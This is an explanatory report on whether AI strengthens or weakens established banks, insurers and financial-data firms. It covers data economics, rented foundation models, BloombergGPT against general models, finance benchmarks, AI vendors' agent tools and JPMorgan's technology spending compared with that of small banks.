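# Does AI entrench established financial firms or erode their position?

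## How AI could strengthen or weaken established financial firms

Banks take deposits and make loans, asset managers invest savings for a fee, and insurers collect premiums and pay claims. These firms have used statistical models for decades to score borrowers and catch fraud. Many now also use foundation models, which are large AI models that developers train on broad data and that many firms can adapt to many tasks.

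Economists, consultants and bankers disagree about how AI will affect incumbents, the firms already established in a financial market, usually with a licence, existing customers and years of records. Some expect AI to entrench incumbents because they have data that rivals cannot get and the money to pay for compute, the computing power that trains and runs AI models. Others expect the incumbents' position to erode once everybody can rent the same strong model, with the benefit going to customers, new entrants or the companies that sell the models.

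The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures US bank deposits, collects results from 4,238 banks and savings institutions. Their combined profit was $90.1 billion in the second quarter of 2026 (FDIC, 2026). It fell to $84.8 billion in the third quarter, still 7% more than a year earlier, according to Haberler's *ABD'de bankaların net kârı 2026'nın üçüncü çeyreğinde 84,8 milyar dolara geriledi* (2026), a Turkish news report on the FDIC's figures.

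### Where the profits come from

A bank makes money mainly by earning a higher interest rate on loans and securities than it pays depositors. The interest it earns minus the interest it pays, as a percentage of its interest-earning assets, is its net interest margin. For US banks, this margin was 3.32% in the second quarter of 2026.

It is tempting to credit the lending for this, since that is where the skill seems to lie. For most banks the deposits matter more. Egan, Lewellen and Sunderam (2017), in *The Cross Section of Bank Value*, treated each US bank as two divisions, one that raises deposits and one that turns the money into income, and estimated how productive each was between 1994 and 2015. A bank is productive at raising deposits if it collects more money than another bank that offers the same interest rate and has the same number of branches. At the end of 2015, for example, the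 regional banks BB&T and SunTrust each had about $150 billion of deposits and paid similar rates, but SunTrust managed it with 23% fewer branches. (BB&T was the better of the two at earning revenue on its assets.)

Deposits accounted for about two-thirds of the median bank's value, though the exact share depends on an assumption about which interest rates count as creating no value. Differences in deposit-raising also explained more than twice as much of the variation in value between banks as differences in lending and investing did, and this comparison does not depend on that assumption. Still, lending contributed more than deposits at 30% to 40% of banks.

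Some of this value comes from customers who do not shop around. Egan and colleagues found that banks with less financially sophisticated customers, in areas with less competition, were more productive at gathering deposits. The profit banks make on money that customers leave in low-paying accounts is called the deposit franchise. An AI agent, a system that takes actions for a user, could move that money to accounts that pay more.

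Private information is another source of profit. A bank that has held someone's account for ten years has a record of their salary, their rent and their overdraft every January. A lender without those records has to rely on the application form. Worse, many of the people who accept its offer are ones the better-informed bank has already turned down. Insurers gain in the same way from knowing who has claimed before.

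Distribution matters too, and outsiders tend to underrate it. Branches, financial advisers, employers' pension plans and the app already on a customer's phone all bring in business that a better product alone might not. Licences and capital requirements also keep competitors out. A firm needs permission to take deposits or write insurance, and it must hold enough of its owners' money to absorb losses. A long line of banking research studies the extra profit that incumbents earn when the law restricts entry. Much of the cost of finance is also fixed. A large bank spends more on compliance and fraud systems than a small one, but far less per customer.

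### Market share, profit margin and who keeps the gain

A bank can have many customers without earning a lot on each one. In the first quarter of 2026, community banks, which are mostly small and local, had a net interest margin of 3.71%, compared with 3.31% for the whole industry, according to the FDIC's *First Quarter 2026 Quarterly Banking Profile* (2026).

AI could push a firm's market share and earnings in opposite directions. For example, a bank with 10% of a $1 trillion loan market and a 3% margin earns $3 billion. If AI helps it win 12% of the market but also helps its rivals make more competitive offers, so that the margin falls to 2%, the bank earns only $2.4 billion. Judged by market share alone, AI would appear to have entrenched the bank, even though its earnings fell.

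Neither number shows who will capture the gains. If AI cuts the cost of processing a loan by $100, the incumbent may keep the $100. An entrant may use the same saving to undercut the incumbent, competition may pass it on to the borrower, or the AI supplier may raise its fees until little is left for anyone else. In *Global Banking Annual Review 2026*, from the consultancy McKinsey, Kapoor, Ledbetter and colleagues (2026) put bank profits worldwide at a record $1.3 trillion in 2025 and predicted that the gains from AI "will go to the banks that move with precision and speed." McKinsey sells advice to banks, and its prediction leaves out customers and suppliers, who are at least as likely to capture the gains.

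### The case for entrenchment

Data is nonrival, meaning that any number of firms can use the same records at the same time without using them up. *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data* (Jones and Tonetti, 2019) models an economy with this property. In the simple version, a firm's output is D^η × L, where L is labour, D is the data the firm can use, and η is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much data matters. Doubling labour alone doubles output, so doubling both labour and data more than doubles it. Output also generates new data, so better access to data leads to more output and then to more data.

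For example, suppose η is 0.1, the industry has 100 equal firms, and each firm's own data and the pooled data of the others get equal weight. If every firm can use all the firms' data instead of only its own, each produces about 67% more with the same workers.

The argument so far favors sharing data and gives incumbents no particular advantage, but firms may not want to share. In the full model, selling data speeds up creative destruction, the process by which better firms displace existing ones, so a firm that owns data may hoard it even when wide use would make society richer. Data is also easier to hoard than know-how, because a company can encrypt its records but engineers take what they know with them when they change jobs. Jones and Tonetti found that if consumers owned the data, they would sell it widely, and the outcome would be close to the best available. Open banking, the rules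 or agreements that let customers pass their account data to other firms, is a partial step toward that kind of ownership.

*The Stability of Data Exchange in Competitive Markets* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that rival firms would agree to pool their data. Pooling improves predictions most for close competitors, because they serve similar customers and face nearly the same prediction problem. But these firms also compete for those customers, and winning them depends on predicting better than the rival. A bank that pools its data could therefore lose customers even if its fraud model improves.

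A separate argument is that data helps large firms grow larger. *Big Data and Firm Dynamics* (Farboodi, Mihet and colleagues, 2019) models firms that must keep guessing the best way to run their business as it changes. Worse guesses lead to worse products. Each sale yields some data about the right answer, so a firm with more sales guesses better, becomes more productive, and so invests and sells more. Farboodi and colleagues call this the data feedback loop. Firms also produce more than they otherwise would in order to collect data. When Farboodi and colleagues matched the model to the sizes of US firms in 2016 and then let firms learn from data, the largest firms became substantially larger.

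Most of the model's other settings are round numbers, so the direction of the result deserves more weight than its size. The model also assumes that every firm takes the market price as given, so the loop explains why a firm with a lot of data might grow, but not whether it could charge more.

In the same model, an entrant can overtake an incumbent. Firms differ in how much data they collect per unit of output. A newcomer that is good at collecting data starts with none, makes poor predictions and loses money, but it learns fast and overtakes the older firm if its investors can cover the early losses. A bank with forty years of records spread over systems that cannot exchange data may well be worse at this than a newcomer. How long the incumbent's head start lasts depends on what the data is used for.

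### When more data stops helping

A firm learns less from each extra data point than from the one before. In the model of Farboodi and colleagues, if the starting uncertainty and the noise in each data point both equal 1, the uncertainty left after n data points is 1/(1 + n). The first nine data points cut it from 1 to 0.1, and the next ninety cut it only to 0.01.

Estimating an average takes few records. Suppose 5% of a lender's customers pay late. The lender's estimate of that rate will typically be off by about 0.2 percentage points with 10,000 records and about 0.02 with a million. The extra precision probably wouldn't change the price of any loan.

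For rare events, however, a smaller firm can have very few examples to learn a pattern from. If fraud occurs once in 10,000 payments, a firm with a million records has 100 examples and a firm with 100 million has 10,000. If those frauds are divided equally among twenty schemes, the smaller firm has five examples of each and the larger one has 500.

The best evidence for this distinction comes from outside finance. *How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?* (Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues, 2025) compared a small search engine with Google. The small engine's results were of similar quality for some types of query. The overall difference in quality came from rare queries, which together made up 74% of the traffic in the data.

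The kind of data a firm has matters as well as the amount. Jones and Tonetti cite work by Bajari and colleagues, who found that Amazon's sales forecasts improved with the square root of the number of weeks of data on a product but hardly improved as Amazon added products to a category. By analogy, a bank might learn more about mortgages from ten more years of mortgage records than from a million new credit card customers.

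In the feedback-loop model, entrants also catch up sooner where the right answer changes quickly, because old data loses its value. Card fraud is presumably like this, since criminals change their methods once a bank starts to block them, so the new payments a large bank sees every day protect it from entrants more than its archive does.

A data advantage that looks small in isolation can grow when firms compete for users, so the common argument that diminishing returns will limit such advantages is incomplete. *Competing Bandits* (2020) simulated learning algorithms that compete for users and found that a small early lead grew into most of the market. Users drift to the slightly better firm, which then gets their data, while the other firm has too few users to learn from.

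AI that learns from fewer examples won't necessarily help small firms catch up with large ones. *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020) accepts that it may, but also explains how it could fail to. For example, if a lending product is usable only at 95% accuracy or above, a better algorithm could raise a large bank's accuracy from 93% to 96% and a small bank's from 80% to 88%. The small bank would improve more, but only the large bank would have a usable product.

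### The case for erosion

On the other side of the debate, AI could favor large banks because they can spread the fixed cost of a model over more customers. Suppose that a useful model costs $100 million to build. That is $2 per customer for a bank with 50 million customers and $200 for a bank with 500,000. If each customer keeps $10,000 at the bank and the model needs rebuilding every year, the small bank cannot compete, because the $198 gap equals 1.98% of the balance, more than half of the average US bank's interest margin.

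If a supplier instead builds one model and rents it to every bank for $5 per customer, the small bank's cost drops from $100 million to $2.5 million. The large bank can still build its own for $2 per customer, but its advantage shrinks from $198 to $3 per customer, or 3 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) of the same balance. Economists call this commoditization, which happens when a capability becomes available to all firms at a similar price and no longer sets them apart. At a rental price of $5, only a bank with more than 20 million customers saves money by building its own model.

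The example makes the small bank look better placed than it is because it leaves out the cost of putting a rented model to work. As *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) describes, the firm that deploys a model must also evaluate its behaviour, connect it to data and tools, and adjust the application to the task. If that work costs each bank $10 million, it adds 20 cents per customer at the large bank and $20 at the small one. The total gap widens again, to $22.80 per customer. That is still a small fraction of $198, but it leaves the small bank at a disadvantage, and the gap falls only if the integration work becomes cheap as well.

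The $5 price is the other weak point. A small bank whose only alternative costs $200 per customer would pay $50, or $150, if it had to. Competition between suppliers keeps the price down, but that competition may be weak. Training a foundation model costs a great deal up front and serving one more customer costs little, which tends to leave a market with few sellers, as Korinek and Vipra (2024) warn in *Concentrating Intelligence*. *Artificial Intelligence markets* (2026), a policy paper on competition, lists strong concentration in compute, data and skills among the risks and predicts that they will intensify. A supplier with market power can take most of the saving for itself through access or usage fees, which is why Athey and Scott Morton (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare*, want economists to study how market power among AI suppliers changes prices and industry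 structure in the sectors that use AI.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, limit suppliers' bargaining power. Developers had published more than 150,000 adaptations of Alibaba's Qwen models alone by August 2026, according to *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, and public tools of this kind can make it cheaper to switch between models. But a company that releases the weights of one model can withhold those of the next. Meta released the weights of its Llama models through 2025, then introduced Muse Spark in 2026 without releasing its weights.

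An AI company might also compete with its customers. By September 2026, Tech.eu's *Could US frontier AI labs dominate banking?* (2026) had collected fintech experts' opinions on this possibility.

### What the shared model still needs

If AI models become a commodity and every bank has the same excellent one at a low price, profits may move to whatever the model depends on rather than disappear.

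In the standard account, from 1986, David Teece argued that inventors often fail to profit from their inventions because the money goes to whoever controls the complementary assets, the things that turn an invention into a product people can buy. EMI, the British music and electronics company, developed the CT scanner and then lost the market to companies that already sold and serviced hospital equipment. As *Going Headless?* (2026) puts it, "the value belonged to whoever owned the complementary assets." The easier an invention is to copy, the more this holds.

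Teece distinguished generic assets, which anyone can rent and which confer no advantage, from specialized assets, which depend on an innovation that could work without them. *Going Headless?* classes proprietary data, the records that one firm holds and rivals cannot buy or copy, as specialized because an AI system could in principle use another source. The strongest position belongs to owners of cospecialized assets, where the asset and the innovation depend on each other. *Redrawing the AI Map* (2026) adds accountability assets, which are valuable because they let a firm defend its decisions afterwards. This category fits finance well. When a bank refuses a mortgage, someone must be able to explain the refusal to a regulator or a court. A licensed firm with audit trails and compliance staff can do that, but a firm does not gain this ability by renting a model.

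Data fits the same pattern. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) describes how general models often fall short in fields such as healthcare and law because the specialist data is confidential, while most organizations that hold the data cannot afford to build a foundation model. Model developers and data holders therefore have to bargain over the gains from working together.

AI may weaken established firms' access to customers. People who once walked into a branch can now ask a chatbot which bank to use. Crosman (2026), in *Why AI models favor fintechs over traditional banks*, reported that ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity recommended Mercury, a financial technology company, far more often than licensed institutions in conversations about small-business banking. This finding doesn't show whether customers opened accounts, and the recommendations may change with the next model.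 Still, if customers choose banks this way, established firms will get less value from their branches and depend more on being recommended by chatbots.

### Four questions for each case

Whether AI strengthens or weakens an established firm therefore depends less on the model's quality than on what the model must be combined with. The same four questions apply to each of the varied cases below.

1. What is scarce? If every competitor can rent the model, the model is not the answer. It may be a stock of rare fraud cases, a licence, cheap deposits, or simply the customer's attention.
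2. Can a rival buy it? Credit bureaus have long pooled borrowers' repayment histories and sold them to lenders, so a history of this kind gives a bank little lasting advantage. The daily movements in a current account are much harder to buy.
3. Can the customer take it elsewhere? A depositor can move money, and may be able to move account records. No single depositor can carry off the patterns that a bank has learned from 50 million accounts.
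4. Does a rule or a supplier control it? A regulator can oblige a bank to share its records or stop a newcomer from taking deposits, and an AI company can raise its price or decide which banks get its best model.

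## BloombergGPT and the general-purpose models that followed

Bloomberg sells financial data and news through the Terminal, a subscription service for traders and analysts. It has collected financial documents for about forty years, and in March 2023 it introduced BloombergGPT, the first large language model built specifically for finance. Few incumbents had a better collection of specialist text, so the model is a good early test of whether such data gives a firm a lasting lead in AI.

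### What Bloomberg built

In *BloombergGPT*, Wu, İrsoy and colleagues (2023) described a model with 50.6 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. They assembled 709 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) to train it. Just over half, 363 billion, came from financial documents dated between 2007 and 2022, and the rest from general sources such as Wikipedia, books, scientific papers and computer code.

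Much of the financial half was not exclusive to Bloomberg. Web pages that Bloomberg had selected as relevant to finance made up 42% of the whole collection, news (mostly from other publishers) 5.3%, company filings 2.0% and press releases 1.2%. Text that Bloomberg had written itself made up 0.7%. A rival could have downloaded the filings, crawled many of the same web pages and bought much of the news. It would have struggled to copy the decades of sorting and cleaning, but that work protected Bloomberg less than exclusive data would have.

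The BloombergGPT team set aside 1.3 million hours of computing on Nvidia A100 chips and used about half of it, running 512 chips for 53 days. *FinGPT* (2023), a paper on a rival project building financial models from openly available data, put the cost of training at $2.67 million, which Bloomberg could easily afford.

Bloomberg was limited more by training text than by its computing budget. At that budget, the usual rule for matching a model's size to its training data called for about 1.1 trillion tokens, more than Bloomberg had. It could have made up the difference with general text, but the team wanted financial text to stay at half of the total and had no more to add.

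Wu and colleagues compared BloombergGPT with GPT-NeoX, OPT and BLOOM, three models that anyone could download. BLOOM had more than three times as many parameters as BloombergGPT. On five public finance tests, BloombergGPT averaged 62.5 out of 100 and the best of the others averaged 54.4. Its lead was much larger on Bloomberg's private tests, which asked whether a text was good or bad news for a company or country. This can be hard to judge, because a headline about 10,000 job cuts reads as bad news but may please shareholders. On news about listed companies, BloombergGPT scored 80 and none of the others scored above 21.

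Bloomberg's staff and contractors wrote the answers to the company's private tests, and many of the test texts, without the answers, were probably in BloombergGPT's training data. The bigger weakness was the choice of models for comparison, which did not include GPT-4, released by OpenAI in the same month as the paper.

### The same tests with general models

Later in 2023, Li, Chan and colleagues ran the five public tests on OpenAI's general models in *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* Several of the team worked for J.P. Morgan's AI research group. The table compares their results with BloombergGPT's, and the last column shows the best small model trained specifically for each task.

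| Test | Task | BloombergGPT | ChatGPT | GPT-4 | Best small model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial PhraseBank | Judge whether a news sentence is good or bad for investors | 51 | 79 | 86 | 84 |
| FiQA | Judge the tone of headlines and posts toward a particular target | 75 | 78 | 88 | 87 |
| Headlines | Sort headlines about gold by what they report | 82 | 75 | 86 | 95 |
| Entity recognition | Find the people, places and organizations in financial agreements | 61 | 52 | 57 | 83 |
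| ConvFinQA | Answer linked questions that need arithmetic on company reports | 43 | 60 | 76 | 61 |

All scores are out of 100. The last row gives the share of correct answers, and the other rows give F1 scores, which penalize both missed and wrong answers.

GPT-4 scored higher than BloombergGPT on four of the five tests and lower on entity recognition. The ranking is more reliable than the margins, because outsiders cannot run BloombergGPT and Li and colleagues had to copy its scores from Bloomberg's paper. Bloomberg's team had also given the models no task descriptions, which probably lowered their scores. On the PhraseBank test, all four models in Bloomberg's paper scored between 45 and 51, while ChatGPT scored 78 without any worked examples. Differences in how the two teams prompted the models probably explain part of that gap.

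GPT-4's training data may also have included some of the questions, since the tests had been public for years. In *FrontierFinance*, Zhang, Koyluoglu and colleagues (2026) list memorized answers among the reasons to distrust scores on older finance tests.

In the last column, however, small models trained on examples of a single task beat GPT-4 by nine points on headlines and 26 points on entity recognition. So specialization still helped in 2023, but it took labelled examples of the exact task rather than a huge financial archive.

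### Why the general models caught up

Li and colleagues suggested that the general models performed better because they were larger. The economics support that explanation. OpenAI can recover the cost of a model from customers in every industry, while Bloomberg had to justify its spending from finance alone. The fixed costs that give a large bank an advantage over a small one therefore put both at a disadvantage against an AI company.

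Much of the skill needed for financial tasks is also not specific to finance. To calculate a company's profit growth from a table, a model has to pick the right two cells, subtract and divide, which it can learn from textbooks and computer code as well as from annual reports. Excluding the doubtful PhraseBank result, GPT-4's lead over BloombergGPT was largest on the test that required the most reasoning of this kind. General reasoning helped much less on entity recognition, which requires following a particular labelling convention.

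BloombergGPT's financial training data ends in July 2022, and *FinGPT* pointed out that financial models go out of date quickly and cost money to retrain. For Bloomberg, the cost was probably a smaller problem than keeping up with the AI companies. A firm that trains its own model has to match each of their new releases, which now come every few weeks. It is usually easier to rent the newest general model and let it look up current filings.

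### What the comparison leaves out

All five tests in the table use text that anyone can obtain. Nobody outside Bloomberg can repeat the private tests, where its model had its widest lead, so it is unknown how GPT-4 would have done on them in 2023.

The tests also measure whether a model understands a sentence about a company, which is quite different from predicting whether a borrower will repay. A bank's account records never appear on the web, so a model can't learn what is in them from general text. The models that lenders and payment companies train on transaction records are a fairer test of proprietary data, and BloombergGPT's fate is weak evidence about them. It is much better evidence about news and filings, where Bloomberg's text was a tidier version of what everyone else could read.

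### Finance tests in 2026

Newer tests measure how well models do an analyst's work using tools for searching filings, reading web pages and calculating. The testing company Vals AI runs one of the best known. Typical tasks include ranking large US banks by how far their capital exceeds the regulatory minimum and judging whether Ralph Lauren could justify buying a struggling rival. In June 2026, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash had the highest score, 57.9%, according to Vals AI's *Finance Agent v2* (2026). Every model answered fewer than 46% of the questions perfectly, and in the two hardest categories, financial modeling and past acquisitions, the best score was 23%.

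By November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 69.5% on version 2.1 of the test, according to Vals AI's *Independent Evaluation, Unbiased Benchmarks*. The change in the test may account for part of the rise. The models near the top, from Anthropic, Google, Alibaba and others, are general-purpose.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) offer a counterexample of sorts in *Mint-Agent*. They took an open 27-billion-parameter model from Alibaba and trained it further for finance. The resulting model came first on six finance tests and tied for first on a seventh, ahead of much larger general models such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8.

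The model's lead over GPT-5.6 Sol on the Vals test is thin. Wang and colleagues could use only the 27 questions that Vals has published, so the 3.7-point margin, averaged over three runs, amounts to one question. The model's lower cost is more impressive, at 21 cents a question against 96 cents for GPT-5.6 Sol. But even if the model is as good as its scores, it does not support the case for entrenchment. Wang and colleagues built the training tasks from company filings, exchange records and public economic statistics, so any competent team could do the same.

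### Falling prices and open-weight models

Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. On some tests it has fallen much faster. Scoring 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025, and less than 18 months later it cost 0.04 cents. That is a 750-fold drop, compared with about 47-fold at the average rate.

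These estimates are for the price of a fixed level of quality, so a firm that always uses the best model does not get the saving. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, Claude Fable 5 cost 56% more per question than Claude Opus 4.8 and scored 9% higher (49.2% against 45.0%).

Their test, which covers 220 investment research tasks, also shows how close open-weight models have come. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 46.4% at 90 cents a question, while Fable 5 cost $4.06. Asking twenty such questions every working day would cost about $20,300 a year with Fable 5 and $4,500 with Kimi K3. Even the larger figure is modest next to an analyst's salary, which is one reason to doubt that price alone will keep small firms out.

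In May 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 led DeepSeek V4, an open-weight model from a Chinese lab that grew out of a hedge fund, by four points on Vals AI's benchmark *Finance Agent v1.1* (2026). In November, the best open-weight model on the harder version 2.1 was Inkling 2 Small, from the American company Thinking Machines. It scored 67.5%, two points behind Fable 5.2. Its list price is 30 cents per million input tokens and $1 per million output tokens, compared with $8 and $40 for Fable. Thinking Machines also makes a version that runs on a laptop, which scored 56.5%.

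The gap is wider for work at a computer's command line, where Inkling 2 Small scored 12.6% on one test and Fable 5.2 scored 65.2%. A bank can therefore choose from many suppliers of AI that reads filings, but it still depends on a few for AI that rewrites its old software, and those few do not always sell their strongest models to everyone.

Open weights also let different companies run the same model, so a customer can change supplier without changing models. Vals AI ran several open-weight models on their creators' services and on three independent hosts, and found no difference in overall accuracy beyond the margin of error. Results on individual tests did vary. For example, Kimi K3 scored 75.8% on legal tasks through its creator, Moonshot, and 60.6% through the host Baseten, so a bank would still have to check a new host's results before switching.

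### AI companies' tools for finance

On May 5, 2026, Anthropic released ten agent templates for financial work, including ones that draft bankers' client presentations, assemble files for identity checks on new customers, and close the books each month. According to Anthropic's *Agents for financial services*, each template combines written instructions for the task, connections to the data it needs and additional models that handle parts of the work. Firms can adapt the templates to their own rules. Anyone with a paid Claude plan can use them alongside desktop software, so a ten-person advisory firm can start from the same templates as a global bank.

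Anthropic has competitors in this market. Samaya AI, the company behind the *FrontierFinance* test, has its own investment research system, and Morgan Stanley has run an assistant for its advisers on OpenAI's GPT-4 since 2023. InvestmentNews' *Anthropic rolls out financial services agents* (2026) described an arms race between Anthropic and OpenAI, and reported that Anthropic had just announced a $1.5 billion joint venture with Blackstone, Goldman Sachs and other Wall Street firms. The venture makes some of the largest incumbents Anthropic's business partners.

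Small banks may get these tools through their existing technology suppliers. FIS, which supplies technology to thousands of financial institutions, is building an agent with Anthropic to investigate suspected money laundering. FIS expects it to cut an investigation from days to minutes, and plans further agents for credit decisions, fraud and deposit retention. This is a supplier's forecast about its own product, but if it is even half right, small banks will get something that only a large bank could have built a few years ago.

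Investors seem to have thought financial-data companies had the most to lose from Anthropic's launch of AI agents for financial services. FactSet's shares fell by as much as 8.1% after the launch and Morningstar's by more than 3%, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Unveils AI Agents to Field Financial Services Tasks* (2026). Yet Claude draws on data from both companies, and both publicly welcomed the launch.

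The fall in share prices makes sense if a data company earns part of its money from the screens analysts use to search and compare figures. Once an agent does the searching, the company keeps its data but may lose the income from those screens, and the AI company stands between it and the customer. But share prices in the hours after an announcement are weak evidence of what will happen, and agents might make the data more valuable because they can read more of it than any analyst could.

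### Internal documents, workflows and client history

The usual reply is that banks will still differ in what they connect to the shared model. Two banks can rent the same Claude, but one may have better research, clearer procedures and longer client records. In *Redesigned workflows are banks' path to a return on AI*, Cao (2026) accepts that models and data matter but argues that the competitive edge comes from proprietary workflows, meaning a firm's own way of organizing the steps of a job.

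Banks have built systems of this kind. Morgan Stanley has one tool that answers staff questions using tens of thousands of the firm's own research reports, and another that turns a client meeting into notes, a draft email and an entry in the client's file. Sisodia (2026) reviews these and similar projects in *Artificial Intelligence in Finance and the Early-Career Skills Shift*, and accepts banks' announcements as evidence of what they have installed but not of any gain in productivity. That seems the right standard. More than 90% of Bank of America's employees use its internal assistant, by the bank's own count, but that could be true without any change in its market share or margins.

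Evidence from outside the banks, in tests by Zhang and colleagues, shows that a model's tools matter a great deal. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 33.0% with only a web search tool and 45.0% with finance tools, including direct access to company filings and market prices. GPT 5.5 went from 20.7% to 43.5%, although Gemini 3.1 Pro did not improve. Samaya's own system scored highest, at 56.0%, but Samaya designed the test. Its system uses custom models as well as custom tools, so the result does not isolate the effect of the tools.

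This partly supports the banks' reply, since a model with good connections and tools clearly beats one without them. But the finance tools in that comparison are open source and the data is public, so a rival could quickly get the same twelve-point gain.

Zhang and colleagues also recorded the source of each answer's expected content. Analysts' professional knowledge supplied 32% of it in questions about whole industries and the economy, and 20% in questions that ask for a list of promising companies. The best systems scored only 39% and 33% on these questions, respectively. The models may lack the know-how held inside firms. But these are also the most open-ended questions, so two good analysts could answer them differently, and a model can lose marks for giving a different answer from the examiner's.

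The best causal evidence that Sisodia cites comes from customer support, where Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that an AI assistant raised productivity on average, and much more for novices than for experienced staff. They think the assistant worked partly by spreading the best workers' habits to everyone else. If that holds in banking, a firm with excellent staff has something valuable to feed into a shared model. But the study did not compare different firms' records, so it cannot show that better records win customers.

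Sisodia leaves out a much-discussed University of Chicago working paper on how well language models analyze financial statements, because it was withdrawn after a co-author reported inconsistencies in replicating it.

Workflows look like the least secure part of the banks' claim. AI companies are already packaging the common ones, and the month-end close differs little between banks. Banks can lose the unusual ones when the staff who know them leave. Large organizations are slow to adopt new ways of working, which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls a bigger obstacle than the ability of the models, according to IntraFi's *Deposit Strategy, Financial Services AI, Stablecoin Debate*, a news digest for bankers. A bank that reorganizes its work early could gain an advantage for a few years, but slow adoption is a temporary barrier and holds back old banks at least as much as new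 ones.

Internal documents are easier to guard, and client history is the hardest for a rival to reproduce, since no vendor sells a record of what a family told its adviser over twenty years. A shared model may even make that record more valuable, because an adviser can now search all of it before a meeting. To find out whether this raises profits, researchers would need to compare banks that connected their client records to a model with similar banks that had not yet done so, tracking how many clients each group kept and what it earned from them. Banks mostly publish counts of users and hours saved, which cannot answer this question.

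## JPMorgan's AI spending and the gap between large and small banks

JPMorgan Chase, the largest US bank, plans to spend more on technology in 2026 than most American banks hold in assets. If spending can give any bank a lasting lead in AI, it should give JPMorgan one, because the bank can spread the cost of a system over tens of millions of customers.

### What JPMorgan spends

JPMorganChase's technology budget for 2026 is about $19.8 billion, its chief operating officer wrote in the latest letter to shareholders. That is 10% more than in 2025, according to EMARKETER's *Dimon frames AI as a core strategic priority for JPMorgan*, and about 19% of the bank's expected total spending of $105 billion.

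AI accounts for only part of the bank's technology budget, and the available figure for AI spending comes from a weak source. An investor news item, *JPMorgan Chase to Spend $19.8B on Technology as Dimon Predicts AI Overhaul*, gives $2 billion for 2025, which would be about 11% of that year's $18 billion technology budget. The same item describes the $19.8 billion as "up from" the $2 billion, as if AI spending had grown tenfold, but the $19.8 billion covers all technology.

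The bank has not published a breakdown. When analysts pressed Jamie Dimon, its chief executive, on the costs and returns of AI, he cited competitive sensitivity and told them to "trust me", according to Particle.news' *JPMorgan Lifts 2026 Expense Outlook by $9 Billion*. He said AI spending would rise but was not the main reason for the $9 billion increase in expenses, which also covers new branches and payments. Headlines like PYMNTS's *JPMorgan’s $20 Billion Tech Bet Could Shrink FinTech’s Innovation Edge* are therefore a poor guide to what the bank spends on AI.

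JPMorgan reports that its staff widely use LLM Suite, an in-house generative AI platform that gives them access to models from outside companies such as OpenAI. So even JPMorgan relies on outside companies for much of the underlying AI, and builds the controls and data connections around it. The bank is also investing in call centers, "personalized client insights" and tools for software engineers.

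Dimon presents the spending largely as defense. In January he said the bank needed it to compete with fintechs such as Revolut and SoFi and with established firms like Charles Schwab (Fortune, 2026). A month later he told investors that JPMorgan had lost market share to the payment companies PayPal and Stripe. "We got beat badly," he said, according to Financial Planning's *JPMorgan invests for new age of competition amid AI fears*. JPMorgan lost that share even though it already had one of the largest technology budgets in finance.

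Other large banks are spending heavily too. Bank of America spent about $13 billion on technology in 2025 and planned to raise its spending on technology development by 10%, according to Business Insider's *Bank of America Is Upping Its Tech Budget*. If JPMorgan and Bank of America both improve their call centers, they may not win customers from each other, and customers get better service at the banks' expense. The spending could still widen the gap with small banks that cannot match it.

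### How a small bank buys AI

JPMorgan's technology budget equals about 0.45% of its $4.4 trillion of assets. A community bank with $500 million of assets that spent the same proportion would spend $2.25 million a year on all its technology. If it also matched JPMorgan's reported AI spending as a share of assets, it would have about $230,000 for AI, enough for one or two engineers.

A bank of that size therefore rarely builds its own AI tools. It rents its core system, the software that records balances and posts payments, from a supplier such as Fiserv, FIS or Jack Henry. When the supplier adds an AI feature, such as one that sorts fraud alerts, the bank adds it to its contract. The supplier usually holds the account records already, so connecting the feature takes the bank little work. The bank then sets its own rules, such as which alerts go to a person, and typically pays by the number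 of accounts or staff it has. The supplier may in turn rely on another company, as with the anti-money-laundering agent that FIS is building with Anthropic.

Financial firms can put the AI they buy into use quickly. The survey behind the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) included 146 companies that sell AI to financial firms. Two-thirds said their clients go from purchase to full use within six months, and a third said within three. However, sellers have a reason to be optimistic, and 11% said it takes more than a year.

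This convenience makes the bank dependent on its supplier. Contracts for core systems often run for five years or more, and moving every account to a rival's software is expensive and risky. The supplier decides which AI features to offer and when, and largely sets the price. Other small banks on the same system get the same features, so the bank may catch up with larger rivals on fraud detection but is unlikely to get ahead of its neighbors.

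Large banks have more choice of AI vendors. At the 50 that the benchmarking company Evident tracks, vendors outside the top seven now supply more than 60% of AI deployments, according to its *AI Use Case Trends in Banking*.

Banks can outsource AI more easily than responsibility for its mistakes. In the Cambridge survey, 28% of vendors that specialize in finance offer products that act with no human in the loop. If one of these products wrongly freezes a customer's account, it is unclear who should be held responsible. Regulators most often chose the regulated firm (38%), but only 16% of vendors agreed, and vendors most often preferred to decide case by case. A community bank could have to answer to its regulator for a decision by a model that it cannot inspect.

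### Patents and research papers

Patents give a longer record of who develops AI in finance. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation by Financial Innovators* (Timmerman, 2026), a Federal Reserve Board study, compared the number of AI patents per firm across types of firms from 2000 to 2020. Nonfinancial companies started with the highest rate, but the rate grew fastest at banks.

Timmerman also measured how concentrated the patents were, in two ways. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index adds up the squares of each firm's share, so it is high when a few firms hold nearly all the patents. The Gini coefficient measures how unequal the shares are. Banks had the highest Herfindahl-Hirschman index, and nonfinancial companies had the highest Gini coefficient.

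The two measures can differ because one group may contain far more firms than the other. If two banks each held half of all bank patents, the index would be 0.5 and their Gini coefficient would be zero. If 50 technology companies out of 1,000 held all the patents in equal shares, the index would be only 0.02, but the Gini coefficient would be 0.95 because the other 950 companies had none.

Timmerman concludes that the technological gap between large and small banks may be widening. The nonfinancial result also suggests that small banks may have few strong outside suppliers to choose from.

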